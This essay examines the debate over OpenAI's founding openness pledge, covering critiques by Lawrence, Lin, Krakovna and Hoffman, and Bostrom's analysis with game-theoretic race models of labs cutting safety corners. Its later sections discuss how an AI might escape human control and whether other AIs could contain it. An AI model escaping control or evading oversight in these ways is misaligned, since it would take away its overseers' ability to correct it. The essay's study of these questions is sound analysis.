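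The objection has two exceptions. First, a laboratory can release the trained weights, which lets people use the system without the original data, though they still need data of their own to adapt it. Lawrence wrote only about recipes and ingredients and did not consider this option, which would be like handing out the cake. Second, a program can sometimes produce its own data, as one learning a board game does by playing against itself. This works where a computer can score the result automatically, which it can do for a game but not for most of what people want from AI.

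Lawrence also suspected that Facebook and Google shared their methods freely because their real value lay in what they knew about their users. Such a company loses little when a rival reads its code, and it gains when students learn its tools and outsiders improve them. Both companies had published code before OpenAI existed, even though they competed fiercely. At the conference, all three threw parties with open bars to attract the best young researchers.

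The next year Google began to share data too. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that it had released links to nine million images with labels in more than 6,000 categories, and a very large collection of videos. This was a limited exception, because Google's own AI had applied the image labels, with some risk of error, and pictures are not the daily record of people's tastes that Lawrence said the companies used to target advertisements.

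OpenAI had no such store of data to protect, and it gained staff by being open. Musk had privately told Altman that attracting talent was the whole point of the announcement. A promise made out of self-interest can still be true, but the motive affects how long it is likely to last. A laboratory that needs researchers more than secrets has good reason to publish, but that reason weakens once it has something that rivals would pay for.

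### Who decides what a good outcome is?

OpenAI said it wanted a good outcome for all. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who studies the ethics of automation, thought it had left out the hardest question: "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (MIT Technology Review, 2015). Some of the backers were known for libertarian views that much of the public might not share. Lin also considered it ethically questionable that Tesla, Musk's car company, was testing unfinished self-driving technology on public roads, and he doubted that removing the profit motive was enough to stop things from going wrong.

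The founders' partial answer was that if AI is an extension of individual human wills, each person can pursue their own idea of the good, and nobody has to define it for everyone. But this is itself a rather libertarian view of what is good. It also doesn't settle what should happen when one person's will harms someone else. Altman expected the well-meaning majority to deal with such cases, but someone would still have to decide which uses the majority's AIs should resist.

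The word "safely" in the launch statement raises the same difficulty, since somebody has to judge what is safe. Altman's private proposals to Musk in 2015 left that judgment to the small group that would govern OpenAI. The public had no part in choosing that group and did not know about the proposals, so Lin's question was a good one even on the most cautious reading of OpenAI's intentions.

Publishing more code would not have settled whose values an AI should have. Goertzel and Pitt, who strongly favoured openness, treated the choice of values as a separate problem and discussed several proposals. The best known is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who suggested giving AI the values that people would share if they were at their best. In Goertzel and Pitt's example, a man often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but sincerely wants to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's scheme would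 disregard the murderous desire. Goertzel preferred to blend the values people actually hold, provided each party agrees that the result keeps enough of what matters most to it. Either scheme needs someone to carry it out and settle disputes about the result. Open source lets people inspect a system's values, if they can find them there, but doesn't give them a say in choosing those values.

### Publishing the goal and keeping the rest

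In August 2016, Viktoriya Krakovna suggested that developers publish the objective function but withhold the code that optimises it, so that the public could judge whether the objective was "sufficiently representative of society's values". She considered the objective the part of the system that mattered most to the public and that they would find easiest to understand.

Krakovna made this suggestion as part of a broader compromise. She divided information about AI into technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts and ethics board members. Following Bostrom's paper, she thought that openness about strategy was probably good in both the short and the long run, while technical openness was good at first but might later intensify a race. She also rejected complete secrecy about code, partly because researchers need to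 publish some of it to get credit and to let others repeat their experiments.

How much would the public learn from an objective function? It is a formula that scores the system's performance, and training is a search for weights that improve the score. A standard choice for the cat program is:

L(w) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The weights are w, and N is the number of photographs. Each xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its correct label, and p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the program gives that label. The sum runs over all the photographs, and a lower L is better. A photograph adds about 0.1 to the sum before averaging if the program gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but about 2.3 if it gives only 0.1. Training therefore pushes the program to give correct labels high probabilities.

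This formula shows that the program should reproduce its labels. If a company replaced the photographs with job applications and the labels with its past hiring decisions, the formula would stay the same, but the program would learn to repeat those decisions, including any prejudices behind them. The public would therefore need the data as well to see what the system is really being trained to do. Krakovna thought data was relatively safe to publish, so she could extend her proposal to cover it, but Lawrence had given a good reason to expect that companies would refuse.

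The part she wanted to hold back was also less secret than the proposal requires. Textbooks already described gradient descent, the basic method for adjusting weights. A rival with the objective, the data and a large computer would still have to find a good network design and tune many settings, which can take a skilled team a long time. Holding back the rest of the code would slow such a rival but might not stop it.

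Even with the right objective, a system may learn to do something its makers did not intend. People specify the goal, but the software works out how to reach it. Fortune (2022) explained in an article about OpenAI's safety work that even the software's creator often cannot follow its reasoning. Alexander's example of contraception also applies here. An inspector who approves the objective still has to test what the system does.

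The idea works best where a developer has written an explicit goal by hand. If a company tells a system to choose the articles that keep people reading longest, the public can understand that goal and object to it without seeing any other code. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had published the goal it actually used. Krakovna conceded that it was hard to verify how much an organisation shares, or to enforce either openness or secrecy. She proposed that the leading AI companies agree on joint guidelines, and saw little harm in trying. Her case for openness about strategy doesn't depend on the split in the code, and such openness would have given Lin at least the names of the people making the decisions.

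### A new rival for DeepMind

By 2017 some critics were less concerned about what OpenAI published than about its existence. The blogger Ben Hoffman made this case most fully in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an undated post that readers were commenting on by 3 April 2017. Hoffman thinks OpenAI did harm whether or not it and DeepMind were doing research that could lead to superintelligence.

If the research was relevant, Hoffman argues, OpenAI made it harder for DeepMind to be cautious. Before OpenAI, DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could stop to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A credible competitor takes away that freedom. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so if one fears that its rival will release an unsafe superintelligence, it may skip some safety work to get there first. The rival sees it hurrying, becomes alarmed, and releases a system that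 is probably safe but not fully tested. This can happen even if neither team is reckless. Like Alexander, Hoffman thinks the danger is greatest in a fast takeoff, when there is only one chance to get the design right.

OpenAI's openness adds to the problem, because other organisations can use its results to become close competitors too, and they may care less about safety than DeepMind did. But one of Hoffman's readers pointed out that most of this argument would apply equally to an OpenAI that published nothing, and suggested blaming AI research organisations in general in the title instead.

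Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, he was happy for OpenAI to share its results, which could do a great deal of good. He objected that OpenAI presented ordinary research as a route to safe superintelligence and so drew money and talented people away from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the control problem. As evidence, he cited a grant that OpenAI had just received from the Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian grant-maker. The grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined.

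So Hoffman objected to openness only in the case he considered less likely. This position is reasonable, since that case could end in extinction, but it means his post supports a narrower conclusion about sharing than its title suggests.

Commenters disputed Hoffman's description of a race between two laboratories. One listed Facebook's AI group, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which were doing advanced research before OpenAI began. Facebook's group gave human-level intelligence as its aim. Hoffman replied that he might have overestimated DeepMind, but that Open Philanthropy also regarded it as the only other serious institution of its kind.

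Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was coming but thought DeepMind had done far more to start it. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game of great cultural importance in East Asia, and had then won all sixty of its games against other professionals. Schreiber expected governments in the region to respond, and noted that Japan was already building a supercomputer for machine learning. He thought the best hope was to make progress on safety quickly and share the results with everyone. He suggested that it might matter less who built the first AI if anyone could test it with a good open-source set of safety tests.

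These replies reduce OpenAI's blame without showing that it was harmless. A new competitor shortens the leader's lead only if it gets closer to the leader than existing rivals are. Whether OpenAI was that close in April 2017 was a matter of opinion. Google Brain is a poor example of an existing rival because Google also owned DeepMind.

Some commenters also doubted that OpenAI would be as open as its name implied. One wrote that everyone he had talked to who was close to the matter agreed that OpenAI was open in name only and would share work only as long as it was safe. Another noted that Sutskever and Brockman had both said they would not release anything dangerous, and he saw no great difference between OpenAI and DeepMind on openness apart from the name. Hoffman found this less reassuring than they did. He called it "strategic ambiguity" and suspected that OpenAI was trying to be known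 as the good guys of AI. He argued that experts should object when an organisation publicly promises something they consider harmful, rather than rely on a private understanding that it won't keep the promise.

### The funder that disagreed and joined

The grant that annoyed Hoffman came from Open Philanthropy, which shared some of the critics' doubts about openness. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks of AI, and how to reduce them, at the launch. It thought that distributing AI broadly might be a good way to reduce the risks but might instead increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep some major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* is one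 of only three sources it listed.

Open Philanthropy added that OpenAI had since published material more consistent with this caution, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI are a reason to treat this with some care. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before publication. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. A funder with these ties might be too ready to believe that OpenAI had changed its position. It had less apparent reason to invent the original disagreement, which made a large grant more awkward to defend. OpenAI's staff also accepted the statement that there had been a disagreement.

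Hoffman and Open Philanthropy drew opposite conclusions from similar worries. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It wanted to be close to such a laboratory, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for safety research. One of Hoffman's readers similarly argued that people who ignored MIRI would listen to the same warnings from a laboratory that did excellent AI research. Hoffman feared that this respectability would instead draw newcomers worried about superintelligence to OpenAI, where they would spend their careers making AI more capable.

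## How could openness make an AI race more dangerous?

A laboratory with a long lead over its rivals can pause to make its AI safe. If it has shared everything it knows, its rivals may be too close behind for it to pause. Bostrom worked through this danger more carefully than the bloggers did, and he also took the benefits of sharing seriously. He asked what would happen if developers became somewhat more open than they already were, while Alexander had asked whether AI should be open.

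Bostrom's paper first appeared in 2016 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed. Krakovna was discussing it by August. The journal Global Policy accepted it that December and published it in May 2017. Bostrom changed nothing of substance for the journal. His main additions were four short policy points and a note on why volunteers write free software, and the 2017 text still describes OpenAI as "recently announced". So OpenAI's leaders could have read the whole argument in the laboratory's first year, and the journal version doesn't cover anything they did in the meantime.

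### Degrees of openness

The big companies were already fairly open in the sense Bostrom uses by default, in that they promptly released code and ideas. Staff and interns also took ideas with them when they left.

A laboratory could go much further by putting webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could listen to management meetings, or by hiring out its employees to help other groups with similar problems. Bostrom therefore calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a laboratory can vary each kind of openness separately. It might publish every paper but no code, or describe its goals in detail but keep its methods secret. He ends up favouring some kinds of openness and worrying about others.

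### The economic case for sharing

Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term. He reaches this view by asking whether openness speeds up AI development, and then whether faster development is good.

Sharing an existing algorithm lets more people benefit at almost no cost, because one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. He expected the gain to be small because so much was already public.

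New research is harder to judge. Companies pay for research partly because they expect to profit from a discovery before others can copy it. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have seen a trade-off here: monopoly profits make today's products dearer but help to pay for tomorrow's inventions. A law that made every laboratory publish might therefore reduce the amount of research. Against this, Bostrom lists several reasons why companies would keep investing:

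- A company needs researchers of its own to understand and use what others discover.
- Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even without secrecy.
- The inventor may own something that the discovery makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits, even if other companies use the same method.
- Publishing helps a company to hire good researchers, as OpenAI's founders knew.

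Publishing would also save laboratories from repeating one another's work, and without patents they would avoid the cost of negotiating over patent rights. Bostrom could not say which effects would be stronger if a law or a change in scientific custom pushed everyone towards openness.

The case is simpler when a single laboratory chooses to be open, as OpenAI did as a non-profit funded by donations, because its competitors can still profit from their own secrets. Bostrom thinks a philanthropic funder would probably speed up progress more by publishing, at least if it paid for theory or general methods rather than a product that competed with commercial ones. But he also mentions a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a philanthropist's free inventions displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

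Bostrom expects faster progress in AI to be good on balance, because automation has made people much better off since the Industrial Revolution, despite serious harm to some of them along the way. He thinks self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most road deaths, which numbered about 1.2 million a year. He also lists harms such as autonomous weapons, cyber attacks, surveillance of dissidents and lost jobs. He would not publish the code for an autonomous weapon, but most deep learning research can't be sorted into helpful and harmful, because people can use the same general method for either.

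That is an argument from precedent, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles earlier machines. Bostrom relies on it for the near and medium term but drops it when he discusses superintelligence, which has no precedent.

### Losing the chance to pause

Over the long term, Bostrom judges openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he calls the political problem, which is how to make sure that those who have advanced AI use it for the common good. The political problem is part of the question of who gains power. The race affects the control problem.

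Bostrom first considers the possibility that openness makes superintelligence arrive sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem. Openness might also speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers tend to publish anyway. On the other hand, nearly 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so a person who cares mostly about people now alive has a strong reason to hurry if superintelligence could save them. A person who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to be careful, but also some reason to hurry, since a superintelligence might prevent other disasters such as nuclear war. Bostrom gives these considerations little weight because he thinks a little more openness would change the date of superintelligence only modestly.

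He gives more weight to the gaps between developers. One laboratory may lead another because it has better ideas, better code, more data or bigger computers. If everyone shares ideas and code, only data and computers separate them, and more developers will be near the front when one of them is about to build a superintelligence.

Suppose, as Bostrom does, that the leader has a fully working AI but needs another six months to design, build and test the means of controlling it. Suppose also that this work starts on 1 January. If the leader is twelve months ahead, it finishes on 1 July, six months before its nearest rival has a working AI. If the leader is only three months ahead, the rival has a working AI on 1 April, when the leader still has three months of control work left. The leader still finishes first if the rival also spends six months on controls, because the rival won't be ready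 until 1 October. But if the rival skips this work, it can launch its AI in April without anyone having made it safe.

The shorter lead is therefore harmless if every competitor is careful, but Bostrom replies that a large enough group will probably include one that isn't. If each competitor has a 10 per cent chance of being reckless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is reckless is about 65 per cent with ten competitors and about 88 per cent with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to pause.

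A close race also makes it hard to accept a safe system that performs worse. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a laboratory that insists on safety may lose its lead at once. The laboratory with a twelve-month lead has six months left after finishing its controls, and can run the slow version while its researchers look for a better one. Bostrom hopes it might also use those months to organise enough international cooperation to stop anyone from launching the unsafe version.

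Alexander's story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral relies on much the same calculation. Bostrom adds that the careful developer may need to pause at the very end because some of the control work may depend on the details of the finished AI. If researchers could instead complete that work years in advance, a careful leader would need only a short pause, so a short lead would be enough. Nobody knew in 2016 which was true, and Bostrom's argument is conditional.

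The size of the effect also depends on where the lead comes from. Publishing an algorithm may remove most of a twelve-month lead that came from that algorithm, but it will remove much less of a lead that came from having far more computers.

### A model of corner-cutting

Bostrom had already helped to put the race into mathematics. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a number of teams, n, competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and an upper limit, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold it back, so

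score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. They did this for three cases, which differ in what the teams know.

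When every team knows every capability, the gap between the best two teams, Δ, decides how safe the winner can be. To win, the runner-up has to cut its safety to slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It prefers to give up as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that

s ≤ Δ/e

so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance. This is Bostrom's worry about close races in its barest form.

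When the teams know nothing, even about themselves, they all choose the same level of safety. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The expected loss from the cut is ε/n, because the team runs the extra risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were close to this state of ignorance in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

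In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to the same maximum. Weak teams cut corners because they know they are weak.

Knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and theirs happen to be 2 and 1.9. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one takes every precaution, a safety level of 1, and there is no disaster. If they can see each other's capabilities, they discover that they are almost level, and the winner's safety level falls to 0.1. Knowledge can also make the race safer. If the capabilities are 1.1 and 0.1, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.55 when it knows only its own capability, and 1 when it can see how far behind the other team is.

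Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are useful for comparing cases, not as forecasts, because the units are arbitrary. In the top row, the risk rises as the teams learn more, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". In the bottom row, where the teams are less hostile, the risk is lower when they know everything than when each knows only about itself, but it is lowest when they know nothing.

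The model doesn't include code sharing, but there is a natural way to add it. Only differences in capability affect who wins, so if shared code brings the teams closer together, it has the same effect as a smaller μ. Halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk in every column. This use of μ extends the model, since Armstrong and colleagues treat μ as a fact about the technology, which is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If shared code also lets more teams compete, the risk rises further in most cases.

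But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend "sharing technologies or discoveries" as one way to build trust and so reduce enmity. Sharing can therefore both raise and lower the risk. When every team knows every capability, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e. If sharing halves both the differences between two teams and their hostility, the chance of disaster stays at 42 per cent. OpenAI's founders could have used this argument if they had been able to show that giving away their research would make DeepMind and Google less determined to win, but their private emails suggest that they were thinking more about how to catch up.

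### Is it really safer not to know?

In his paper on openness, Bostrom mentions the curse of information only in a note and attributes it to "one simple model". He was right to be cautious, because in that model the team with the best score always wins, and the teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. Later researchers have dropped each of these assumptions, and the case for keeping capabilities secret has weakened.

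In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where a better score improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. When small leads are nearly decisive, the earlier result holds, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American wartime atomic bomb project. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

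Letting the competitors react to each other makes a bigger difference. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that firms cannot observe and respond to each other in a model where each chooses its safety level only once. In their own model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and the danger grows with the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to notice and stop too. If the firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

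Fudenberg and Koh still call transparency "double-edged", because a firm that can quickly detect that a rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. They also find that if firms trust each other's rationality too little, they always race to disaster. This is close to Bostrom's fear that some competitor will go ahead whatever the others do.

Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to slow down, pause and start again. The economists find that two firms with equal capabilities may both pause out of self-interest if the risk of disaster is high enough, provided that their capabilities aren't already too far ahead of safety research. Each firm knows that the other could resume the race. If the risk is low, the firms race. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm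 that secretly resumes can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

Two firms in a close race may still manage to pause together if they watch each other and would both suffer from a disaster, although Bostrom feared that such a race could remove that option. This is a much stronger reason to disclose capabilities than to publish code, which brings in more competitors, some perhaps unknown to the others, and makes it more likely that one won't stop.

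### What outsiders can contribute

Bostrom also looked for ways in which openness might help with the control problem. Most obviously, it would let outside experts examine an AI and fix its faults. But he noted that it would also let outsiders make the AI more powerful, a difficulty Goertzel and Pitt had not addressed when they argued that more people examining an AI would find more faults. If openness helps both kinds of work equally, everything happens faster and safety is no further ahead.

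Bostrom therefore needed a reason why outsiders would help safety more than capability. He suggests that developers find out fairly quickly if their AI is less capable than they thought, because it fails at its tasks, but may get no such warning about safety until it is too late. A team whose members reassure one another can therefore stay wrong about safety for longer, and has more to gain from a sceptical outsider. Bostrom compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, in which the flu researchers who do the work disagree with epidemiologists, who work in a neighbouring field, about whether it is wise.

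Bostrom's other reason is that outsiders may spend more of their effort on safety than the developer's own staff would, because everyone benefits from safety while the profits from a more capable AI go mostly to its owner. This is plausible for academics with grants to study safety, but less so for volunteers in general. Bostrom concedes in a note that volunteers may find it more fun, or better for their careers, to make the AI more powerful.

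If a laboratory is unusually public-spirited, outsiders might care less about safety than its staff do, and openness would then dilute its efforts. But Bostrom adds that most groups will think they are unusually public-spirited whether or not it is true, so they could easily use this exception to excuse secrecy. Hibbard had made a similar point when he asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good.

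Openness about what AI can do, and how soon it may do more, would help people outside the laboratories prepare. Governments and funders could see when the control problem was becoming urgent and put more money into it. A government might also use the information to take over the leading project. Bostrom is unsure whether that would be an improvement, since it depends on who would otherwise run it.

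Finally, a firm promise to share the benefits of AI could make developers less desperate to win the race. A developer that expects to do well even if it loses has less reason to hurry and is easier to persuade to cooperate. In the 2013 model, such a promise lowers e, the enmity between teams. Others have to believe the promise, which is a problem for any laboratory that intends to stop sharing later.

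Few of these benefits require a laboratory to publish its code. Governments can plan using forecasts and test results. A laboratory can let selected researchers examine its AI without giving them a copy, although they would depend on the laboratory to show them everything that mattered. But Bostrom's worries about the race are mostly about sharing code and scientific ideas, so the journal version recommends "partial openness", in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise the project's plans and goals.

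### Which kinds of openness did Bostrom favour?

Bostrom gives a separate verdict on each kind:

| What the developer shares | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Good in the near term, probably harmful when superintelligence is close | Sharing spreads useful technology, but it narrows the leader's lead. If superintelligence is far off, today's results will have spread by then anyway. |
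| Data | Much the same as for ideas and code | Developers must also protect users' privacy. Many data sets suit only one application and would do little for research. |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Everyone can use them. The developer should avoid giving away too much else in the process. |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare and keep watch, but the race may become more intense. |
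| Values, goals and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely shared goals can attract more support, and rivals who trust a project have less reason to cut corners. |

OpenAI's launch promises mostly belong in the first row, since they concerned papers, code and patents. Bostrom's assessment of that row depends on timing, and he did not object to what OpenAI was likely to publish in 2016. His objection applies to Altman's statement to Levy that even an AI smarter than people would be open source.

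Bostrom's verdict on openness about capabilities has held up less well than his others. His doubt about the race came from the 2013 model, and later models support disclosure more than that one did. With those models available, he might reasonably have moved his verdict closer to "good".

He calls his conclusions "tentative and preliminary". He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and aimed mainly to list the relevant considerations. He attaches no probabilities to his claims, so a reader can't work out how much near-term benefit would justify a given increase in the risk of extinction. The case against open code also depends on several questions he leaves undecided, including whether work on controlling AI has to come last and whether computers or ideas will be scarcer.

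Among the people he thanks for comments are Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind. They had an interest in a paper on the value of a comfortable lead, because DeepMind was widely thought to be ahead. But he also thanks about fifteen others, including Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI by the time of the Open Philanthropy grant. The central idea is also older than OpenAI. Armstrong and colleagues had shown in 2013 how close competition leads to corner-cutting, and they thanked only two fellow researchers, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

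## Would spreading AI widely prevent a concentration of power?

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness would make it harder for one developer to take all the benefits of advanced AI. He quoted Musk's remark to Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". In a close race, a careful laboratory could lose its chance to pause, but no laboratory would be far ahead of the rest, so more people would have a say in the future.

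But Bostrom also thought the political effects of openness were probably bad on balance, at least for someone who mainly wants to reduce the risk of extinction and comparable disasters. Sharing code doesn't give others everything that makes an AI's owner powerful, and a world with many powerful owners has its own dangers.

### Who has the computers?

Neil Lawrence had pointed out that developers who use the same algorithms still have different computers and data. Bostrom considered how this would affect politics.

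Bostrom expected publishing AI algorithms to favour people and institutions that were already rich and powerful. The rich can buy computing power, and governments can control some of it. In 2016 computing power also had many owners in many countries, whereas a breakthrough in algorithms could happen suddenly in one laboratory that kept it secret. Bostrom thought a company was more likely to get a decisive lead through such a breakthrough than by acquiring most of the world's computers. If he was right, publishing algorithms would remove the likelier route to a monopoly, and influence over AI would roughly follow existing wealth and political power.

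Some people would welcome the publication of AI code because it would give governments and ordinary citizens more influence than a company that happened to be good at AI. But power would be less evenly distributed than OpenAI had described at its launch. A student with a laptop and a government with a data centre could download the same program, but the government could run thousands of copies. Publishing code would also make it harder for a government to take over AI development, because there would be less secret technology to seize.

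*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still describes control over computing as "fairly widely distributed". But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies the cost of computing as the most immediate source of concentrated power. A company with more computers can build better models, attract more customers and spend the revenue on more computers. The two descriptions are compatible, because many people own some computing power but few own enough to train a leading model. Bostrom compared a monopoly based on ideas with a monopoly based on computers, but said little about the case in between, where a handful of companies own most of the computers needed to train leading models.

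Free models haven't removed this advantage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research that found closed models had 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. The revenue figure exaggerates the gap, since people who give a model away don't expect to earn much from it, but the gap in use is harder to explain.

### A lone researcher against a group of ten

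Openness could instead favour small groups if computers are plentiful and ideas are scarce. Suppose the world already has enough hardware to run a superintelligence and lacks only the right algorithm. If laboratories keep their work secret, each has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, which is much easier for a large group. Publishing would let every group start from the same ideas, so a small one could win by making only the final discovery.

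Bostrom illustrates this with a small model. An AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year, independently of other people. Within y years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and a group of n researchers who tell each other everything finds it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

Building an AI requires all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed, and its advantage grows with the number of ideas.

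Bostrom gives no numbers, but an example shows how quickly a larger group's advantage grows with the number of ideas needed. If r is 0.1, a researcher takes ten years on average to find a particular idea. Over five years, p is about 0.393 for a lone researcher and q is about 0.993 for a group of ten, so q/p is about 2.52. With ten times as many people, the group is 2.52³, or about 16, times as likely to succeed if the AI needs three ideas, and about 100 times as likely if it needs five.

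| | Lone researcher succeeds within five years | Group of ten succeeds within five years | Group's advantage | Lone researcher finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret research, three ideas needed | 6% | 98% | 16 times | 0.9% |
| Secret research, five ideas needed | 0.9% | 97% | About 100 times | 0.2% |
| Published research, one idea missing | 39% | 99% | 2.5 times | 9% |

The last column assumes the two race with no time limit. When only one idea is missing, the lone researcher wins one race in eleven, in exact proportion to the number of people on each side. When everything is secret and the AI needs three ideas, the lone researcher wins about one race in 111.

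Small teams could do better still if there were many of them. If a hundred people worked separately on the last idea, one of them would beat the group of ten about 91 per cent of the time. If each had to find all three ideas alone, the chance would fall to about 37 per cent. So openness could make it more likely that the first superintelligence ends up with somebody working in a garage whom nobody had chosen and nobody was watching.

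These figures are only an illustration, and Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It assumes that researchers are equally able, that groups cooperate perfectly and that everyone has enough computing power. The last assumption matters most. If AI continues to need enormous data centres, a person working alone who finds the final idea will still have to persuade a data centre's owner to run it. Bostrom did not know whether computers or ideas would be scarcer, so he could not say whether openness would help or hurt existing powers.

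### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Altman had told Levy that the AIs of decent people would contain a bad person's AI. Bostrom examined the related hope that if one AI escaped human control, others of similar ability would stop it from doing extreme damage. He called this a "quite problematic" argument for openness.

Other AIs can protect people from a rogue AI only if those AIs are on people's side. Bostrom draws a comparison with the other human species that once shared the Earth with ours. Competition among modern humans did little to help those species survive. The argument for spreading AI as a safeguard therefore assumes that people control most of the AIs, even though the safeguard was meant to protect people if control failed.

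The AIs might also all fail in the same way. If laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may be slight variations on one design and share the same flaw. Openness could therefore increase the number of AIs while reducing the differences between them, and Bostrom could not tell whether they would be more diverse overall.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes on thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models with the same underlying design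 agreed more often, which supports Bostrom's worry about shared code. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Choosing a wrong answer on a test is also very different from escaping human control. Still, the results are a reason not to count fifty AIs as fifty independent safeguards. They also weaken Bostrom's case against openness, because sharing code adds less to the danger if AIs become alike even when companies develop them separately.

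Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes tests in which copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions. The correlation between two copies' errors averaged about 0.68, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. With a correlation of ρ, N copies are worth

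N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, so ten copies are worth about 1.4. Even a million would be worth less than 1.5, because the formula can never give more than 1/ρ. If Altman's many AIs were copies of one free program, their number would offer little protection against a mistake that the program tended to make.

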